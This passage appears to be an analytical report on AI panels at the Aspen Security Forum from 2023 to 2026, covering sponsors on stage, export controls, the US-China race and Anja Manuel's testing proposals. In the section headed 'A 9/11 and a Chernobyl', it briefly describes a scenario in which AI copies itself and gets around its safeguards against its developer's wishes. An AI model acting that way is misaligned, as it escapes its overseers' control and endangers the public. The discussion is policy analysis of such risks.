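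No serving official of the US executive branch took part in any of the four AI sessions in 2025 and 2026, though Arati Prabhakar, the White House science director, had joined the AI panel in 2023. The 2024 AI session had no serving official either, but that same morning Neuberger, then a deputy national security adviser, appeared with Walker in the Aspen Security Forum's *Securing Trust in the Global Digital Economy* (2024). Walker argued there for using AI in cyber defence, as he later did in his paper for the workshop collection.

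The Pentagon's boycott cannot explain the whole gap, because officials from other departments could have spoken about AI. Trump's trade representative, Jamieson Greer, came in 2026 to talk about trade. Three of the nine people the Pentagon withdrew also appeared that year, after leaving their posts. One of them, the former intelligence chief Trey Whitworth, moderated a talk about a book on Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI programme.

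### The 2026 sessions

No AI lab had a speaker in either AI session in 2026. The speakers at "What's Next" were a Dutch minister, a venture capitalist, a chip company's lobbyist and the head of a foundation. According to the Aspen Security Forum's recap, they discussed quantum technology, code-breaking and AI-enabled cyberattacks. The minister, Van Weel, said AI was becoming one of the most hated technologies before people had really used it. He said the Netherlands had fallen behind in using AI partly because "we've been scaring people about AI" or regulating it too soon.

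Manuel's comparison with medicines suggests a different explanation. People take a new drug partly because they know someone has tested it, so well-chosen rules might make them more willing to use AI. The recap does not mention testing before release, although two weeks earlier Anthropic had restored the two models that the government had made it withdraw. The panel may still have discussed testing, since recaps are short.

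"Agents of Change" was about who gets American AI technology. Al Kaissi, whose company, G42, is from the United Arab Emirates, compared AI to a sport in which a team cannot win by defence alone. Export controls were the defence, he said, and spreading the technology abroad, with safeguards, was the offence. Two days earlier the US Commerce Department had lifted restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips, as Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reported. Al Kaissi was therefore defending a policy that had just helped his country and probably his company.

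Chhabra would have been a good person to answer him, but he was on the China panel the day before. According to the Aspen Security Forum's recap of that day, the panel covered the race for the lead in AI, but the recap does not quote him on it. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, he put the American lead over Chinese models at six to nine months, shorter than the year or two that most experts at the 2024 workshop estimated. He thought it could be about 18 months if Chinese developers stopped training their models to imitate American ones. In Senate testimony, Chhabra (2025) said that China was meaningfully behind only in computing power, because it could not make enough advanced chips.

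If he is right about chips, a policy of selling more of them abroad depends heavily on keeping them out of Chinese hands. The two men partly agree, since Chhabra called at Aspen in 2025 for more financing of data centres abroad so that other countries would use American AI. Each also has a commercial interest, as G42 wants chips and Anthropic benefits when Chinese rivals lack them. A joint panel would have produced a more useful discussion of export controls than either session alone.

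### Supporters on the stage

Some of the organisations that support the forum also supply its speakers. The Aspen Security Forum thanked eight Premier Partners in 2026, and all except the Rockefeller Foundation had someone on the main stage. Amazon and Dow Jones each had a speaker on trade, Anduril had one on NATO, Vantor on space and Microsoft on digital security. Intel and the Hewlett Foundation supplied two of the four speakers on "What's Next".

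The eight other supporters the forum thanked, including Anthropic and Google, had far fewer speakers. Chhabra was their only main-stage panellist, although Financial Times journalists moderated several sessions and the head of the NobleReach Foundation gave a book talk off the main stage. Google had no speaker that year, and neither did OpenAI, which was not listed as a supporter.

The gap between the two groups suggests that Premier Partners are more likely to have a speaker, but it does not show that anyone buys a place. Companies that care about national security have reasons to both support the forum and send people to it, and most organisers would want Microsoft or Anduril on such a programme anyway. Some speakers may also be invited through personal ties. Chhabra, for example, is a visiting fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, which Rice directs. The forum lists its supporters only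 by name and does not say whether they can propose speakers or subjects.

Companies have had more obvious control away from the main stage. In 2024, the AI security breakfast took place in a pavilion named after Google, which supplied the moderator and one of the four speakers. The others came from Intel, Anthropic and IBM. A year later, OpenAI also hosted its own event, a war game. Guests at both events could see who the host was, but this is harder to tell on the main stage. The 2026 agenda labels a few sessions as partnerships, including one with a university's school of global affairs, but doesn't label "What's Next" this way. Guests would have to check the separate list to learn that half the panel came from Premier Partners.

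The partners in Manuel's consultancy also speak regularly at the forum. Rice and Stephen Hadley spoke in 2026, and Robert Gates in 2024 and 2025. Rice was on one of the five AI sessions in the table, and Manuel was on another. All of them would be natural choices for a security conference without the business connection, but some of the firm's corporate clients could have a direct interest in export controls or AI rules. The agendas list the firm beside Hadley, Gates and Manuel, but not beside Rice. They do not name the firm's clients, so the audience cannot tell whether a speaker is discussing rules that affect a client.

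## Manuel on stage as moderator, interviewer and panellist

Manuel gives opening or closing remarks at the forum every year, but she seldom moderates sessions on AI. Journalists moderated all seven main-stage AI sessions from 2023 to 2026, two of which were in 2023. Besides the panel with Prabhakar, the Aspen Security Forum's *Agenda* (2023) lists one on democracy and AI, with Microsoft's president and a cybersecurity chief from the National Security Agency. Manuel was a panellist at two of the seven sessions. The table adds her other recent appearances on AI or related subjects.

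| Date | Session | Manuel's role | Who she appeared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 July 2023 | The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence | Panellist | Prabhakar, Walker, Heidi Heitkamp |
| 21 July 2023 | New Technologies and Old Treaties | Panellist | Mark Esper, Bonnie Jenkins |
| 16 July 2024 | The China Challenge | Panellist | Eric Schmidt, Alan Estevez, Stephen Biegun |
| 17 July 2025 | Book talk on *Genesis* | Probably interviewer | Craig Mundie |
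| 18 July 2025 | Power, Security, and Influence in the AI Era | Panellist | Walker, David Petraeus |
| 10 December 2025 | The China Challenge (DC Edition) | Panellist | Biegun, Michael Pillsbury |
| 15 July 2026 | Fireside chat | Interviewer | Jamieson Greer |
| 16 July 2026 | Troubled Waters (on the Indo-Pacific) | Panellist | Rahm Emanuel, Michael Fullilove |

### Her interviews

Manuel sometimes moderates. The Aspen Security Forum lists her as the group's director and as moderator of a discussion with Nye and Wolfgang Ischinger, chairman of the Munich Security Conference.

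In July 2026 Manuel interviewed Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, for 45 minutes. They covered tariffs, export controls, American manufacturing and the need to depend less on China, according to the Aspen Security Forum's recap. *Fireside Chat with US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer* (2026), a notice from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, is even more general. Neither mentions chips or AI, though chips may well have come up under export controls. It would have been a good time to ask about them, because the Commerce Department had lifted restrictions on chip exports to the Gulf the day before, and Manuel had criticised chip sales to China seven months earlier.

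Her 2025 book talk was more directly about AI. Mundie, formerly of Microsoft, wrote *Genesis*, a book about the technology's promise and dangers, with Schmidt and the late Henry Kissinger. The Aspen Security Forum's *2025 Agenda* (2025) lists Mundie and Manuel for half an hour over lunch without calling either the moderator. She did not write the book, so she was almost certainly there to interview him.

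In *SITREP*, Anderson, one of the guests, described the conversation that followed the talk but not what Manuel asked. Mundie and several people with government experience discussed technical and policy safeguards against international conflict and runaway AI. Anderson found this more encouraging than that morning's panel with OpenAI and Anthropic, which he thought was mostly a complaint that people did not trust the companies' products.

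### Two panels in 2023

Prabhakar told the 2023 AI panel that nobody yet had the tools to know whether a model was safe and effective. Axios based its headline, *White House can't say what AI is safe* (2023), on this admission. According to the Aspen Security Forum's transcript, Manuel then said that the government might be able to regulate models that cost $100 million or more to train, because they belong to big, known companies. But with the many cheaper models, some of them open source, she said "you sort of despair" of setting standards and sticking to them. She asked whether that was fair, and Prabhakar agreed.

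It was a sensible point, and a year later Manuel limited her own testing proposal to the largest models. But the question invited agreement and moved the discussion away from what Prabhakar had just admitted. Neither Manuel nor the moderator, Ryan Heath of Axios, asked whether companies should keep releasing models in the meantime.

Manuel was then also doubtful about the comparison on which she later built her essay. On whether AI should have an agency like the FDA, she said "Probably not because it's a general purpose technology," and added that every analogy with an older technology was imperfect. In 2024 she used the FDA comparison to argue for compulsory tests. The two positions are compatible, since a government can require tests without creating one agency for all of AI, but she had clearly become more confident that drug regulation was a useful guide.

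Two days later she discussed new weapons with Esper, a former defence secretary, and Jenkins, the State Department's under secretary for arms control. She began by saying that she was not an arms control expert, according to the transcript of the Aspen Security Forum's *New Technologies and Old Treaties* (2023). She then warned that AI could write malicious code, guide drones that pick and attack targets on their own, and help people design poisons. She described researchers in Switzerland whose AI had come up with 40,000 toxic substances in a couple of hours. She was probably thinking of an experiment that an American company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, ran for a Swiss conference. The company used software to predict the molecules but did not make them.

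Her most specific proposal was to keep AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons. She had argued for this in the Financial Times earlier that year, and she thought it was the best place to start because everyone could agree on it. She said participants in an unofficial dialogue between Americans and Chinese had already done so. The moderator, David Sanger of the New York Times, pointed out that people at the Pentagon were talking about a human "on the loop", not necessarily "in the loop". Manuel left the details to Esper, who wanted a person in the loop for nuclear decisions but also wanted AI to analyse the warning signs beforehand.

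That combination is harder to regulate than an automatic launch. A president with a few minutes to act on a warning compiled by AI still makes the decision, but has little chance to check the AI's work. Sanger raised the shortage of time and asked how anyone would verify an agreement. Jenkins replied that the means of verification were not there yet.

Manuel defended imperfect agreements by saying that people still steal and commit murder, but nobody thinks we should therefore have no laws against it. But laws against theft work partly because the police can catch thieves, and Jenkins had just said that nobody could reliably catch a country that cheated. Her historical argument was stronger. The United States proposed UN control of nuclear technology in 1946, and the first real arms control treaty came only in 1963, so an early failure need not be final. She also thought that the United States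 could be "magnanimous" because it was ahead in AI, though she soon came to doubt that lead.

### With Schmidt and Estevez in 2024

Schmidt, formerly of Google, was the optimist on the panel that opened the 2024 forum. In the Aspen Security Forum's *The China Challenge* (2024), he said that for Nvidia's A100, an important chip from two years earlier, China had to rely on the ones it already had, stolen ones and inferior copies. He said American chips were by then two to three times as powerful, and he expected the gap to grow to five times and then ten. He said only two Chinese companies, Alibaba and ByteDance, were training large models on any significant scale.

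Estevez, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, was a little more cautious. He said his department restricted only the most capable chips and the equipment to make them, and that Huawei could already produce a decent AI chip by brute force. Manuel said you could win a race by hobbling the other runner or by running faster. She wanted more of the second, and complained that Congress had authorised $175 billion for basic research but provided little of it.

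Manuel also corrected Schmidt on export controls. The moderator, Demetri Sevastopulo of the Financial Times, had asked whether the controls cost American companies income that they would otherwise spend on research. Schmidt dismissed this by pointing to Nvidia's enormous value. Manuel replied that the argument was about the companies that make chip equipment. Schmidt conceded the point but added that China was also holding itself back by trying to build its own machines.

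But nobody challenged Schmidt's account of the Chinese developers, and it soon looked out of date. A year later Manuel told the forum that there were probably 15 other exceptional Chinese models behind DeepSeek's.

### "Power, Security, and Influence in the AI Era"

The July 2025 panel lasted half an hour, and its speakers agreed about most things. Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, began with Ukraine, whose commander had told him his forces used almost 7,000 drones in one day. Petraeus expected algorithms to fly most such systems before long, with people setting the mission and its limits in advance. Manuel then turned to China, saying that she and Walker were in "heated agreement" and that she thought "this is the year that the Chinese achieve parity with us". Walker called the race neck and neck but also said the United States was months ahead, down from years.

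The moderator, Mary Louise Kelly of NPR, asked what parity meant and what the Chinese would be able to do as well as Americans. Manuel mentioned the strong Chinese models, then turned to how people use them. She said every schoolchild in China would have AI lessons from that September, whereas the United States was taking "baby steps". How people use AI may matter more than which country has the best model, and Walker made a similar argument about adoption, but Manuel did not answer Kelly's question.

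On policy, Manuel gave the Trump administration "an enormous amount of credit" for bringing in technologists, making power plants easier to build and trying to get drones through the Pentagon's bureaucracy faster. Petraeus, who thought companies, officials and members of Congress were still protecting old weapons, said, "Trying, trying." Manuel said the Pentagon used to remind her of the Titanic, with the iceberg in sight and nobody turning the ship, but that the administration was doing a really good job of changing course.

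The same Pentagon had withdrawn its speakers from her forum four days earlier. An organiser who wants officials to come back has a reason to be generous to them, and the audience could not know how much this affected her. She left out at least one awkward subject. The administration had reversed itself that week and allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chip to China, but nobody on a panel about the race with China mentioned it.

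Kelly asked Walker how Google stopped hostile states and terrorists from misusing its models, and how it balanced that against making money, a question that Google's own AI assistant had written for her. Walker said that Google built firm guardrails into its models, had teams that tried to break them, and worked with other companies on safety research. When Kelly pressed him for an example of Google giving something up, he described a model that could recognise speech at a distance. Google worried about surveillance, so it published only the part that could help people with hearing problems at close range.

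It is a good example of restraint, but by his own account it was a few years old. It does not show what Google would do if a test found a serious danger in its newest model while competitors were about to release theirs. Kelly didn't ask him for a more recent case.

### A "9/11" and a "Chernobyl"

Asked how it would all end, Manuel described two kinds of disaster and stressed that neither was inevitable. In a "9/11 of AI", someone, such as a terrorist with the equivalent of a PhD in chemistry or biology "sitting on their shoulders", would use the technology to do harm in the physical world. In a "Chernobyl of AI", the technology itself would cause the harm by copying itself or getting around its safeguards.

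The distinction is useful because the two dangers need different defences. A company can make misuse harder by training a model to refuse certain requests or by checking who its customers are. Neither would help much with a system that acted against its developer's wishes. The historical names fit less well, since Chernobyl's operators were running a badly designed reactor with safety systems switched off. People and technology both failed there, and an AI accident could easily happen the same way.

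Kelly raised the second danger with Walker through the thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips. She said he put the chance of this at very small but not zero. Walker called this the alignment problem, which means making sure models do what people want, whether that is ordering one pizza instead of ten or "not doing grievous harm". He said Google took the research seriously, then talked about how much technology had improved human life. Nobody asked how Google would know a model was aligned, or how small a chance of catastrophe was acceptable.

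Manuel's own answer was to test models before release. She praised the UK's institute as "completely not woke", thought that Google and others had their models tested there voluntarily, and hoped for more such work "before we have a disaster". She didn't repeat her argument that testing should be compulsory. Walker had opposed a single AI regulator in the 2024 workshop collection, so the panel had a real disagreement to discuss but never did so.

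They also missed a problem with open models, which anyone can download. If the Chinese were about to catch up, and many of their best models were open, Google's guardrails and voluntary tests in London would address only part of the danger. Manuel knew about this problem and had told the arms control panel in 2023 that controls could not reach open-source models.

### Checking what she said

Manuel told the audience that Rishi Sunak had started the UK institute three or four years before. He launched it in November 2023, about 20 months before she spoke, and he was not yet prime minister three years before she spoke. Her count of 14 safety institutes worldwide also looks high. The international network of these institutes began with ten members in November 2024, although other countries, including India, announced institutes later. These slips do little to weaken her argument, but they made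 government testing sound better established than it was.

At the DC Edition in December 2025, Manuel, who had just come back from China, said that Chinese language models were "basically neck and neck" with American ones. In the Aspen Security Forum's *The China Challenge* (2025), she also said that the United States had a real lead in the most advanced chips, and that it was a mistake to let China buy Nvidia's H200. American officials hoped to keep China dependent on US technology, but she thought the Chinese would take the chips and go on building their own. In 2023 she had warned against "any illusions" that chip controls would really slow China down. She thought even then that some controls were right, but by 2025 she put more weight on them.

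Manuel's forecast was probably wrong if parity means that the best Chinese model equals the best American one. Chhabra, who works for Anthropic and so has an interest in the answer, put the American lead at six to nine months, which is closer to Walker's "months ahead". But Manuel was right that Chinese models were catching up, and a gap of a few months makes little difference for many everyday uses. In June 2026 the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot released several highly capable open models, according to the National Committee on US-China Relations (NCUSCR, 2026).

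Manuel's wording was more careful by July 2026, when David Gura of Bloomberg interviewed her at the forum. She warned of "extreme cyberwarfare enabled by AI" and said the race with China was no longer just about chips. Open models like DeepSeek's were "nearly as good" as Anthropic's Mythos, according to the summary in CISAC's *Entering Era with 'Extreme Cyberwarfare Enabled by AI'*.

"Nearly as good" is compatible with a gap of several months, but it is unclear what the models are nearly as good at. A model can come close to Mythos at writing or ordinary programming and still be much worse at breaking into computers, the skill that matters for cyberwarfare. Her warning is reasonable even if the Chinese models are somewhat behind. Anthropic can limit who uses Mythos, but a developer can't withdraw a model after publishing it, so defenders may have only a few months to fix the weaknesses that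 such models can find.

### An organiser with opinions

Manuel's knowledge improved some of these sessions. She corrected Schmidt about the chip industry, and she brought a practical proposal on nuclear weapons to a panel that could have kept to generalities. She was also willing to criticise an administration whose officials she wanted at the forum. In December 2025 she gave it a "mixed scorecard", praising its work on electricity permits and defence buying but objecting to cuts in science funding and to the chip sales.

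She also has business interests in some of the subjects. While discussing Taiwan that day, she pointed out a business partner in the audience and said "we talk to American companies all day long". This helped listeners, because the session's speaker list identified her only by her Aspen titles.

Using outside journalists as moderators limits the loss of neutrality, but those journalists are guests at Manuel's event. Sanger introduced her in 2023 by saying that nobody he knew in Silicon Valley thought more subtly about AI and weapons. He then asked her some difficult questions, so the compliment did little harm. Near the end of the 2025 panel, Kelly asked for a quick question from the audience, and Manuel said, "I think we should just stop there." She may only have been doing her job as organiser by keeping the programme on time. But she was also one of the panellists who would have to answer,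 and Kelly was right to take the question anyway.

The panel's easy agreement was a bigger problem than any favouritism. Kelly could have fixed this without another speaker by asking Manuel whether the tests she praised should be compulsory, and then asking Walker whether Google would accept that.
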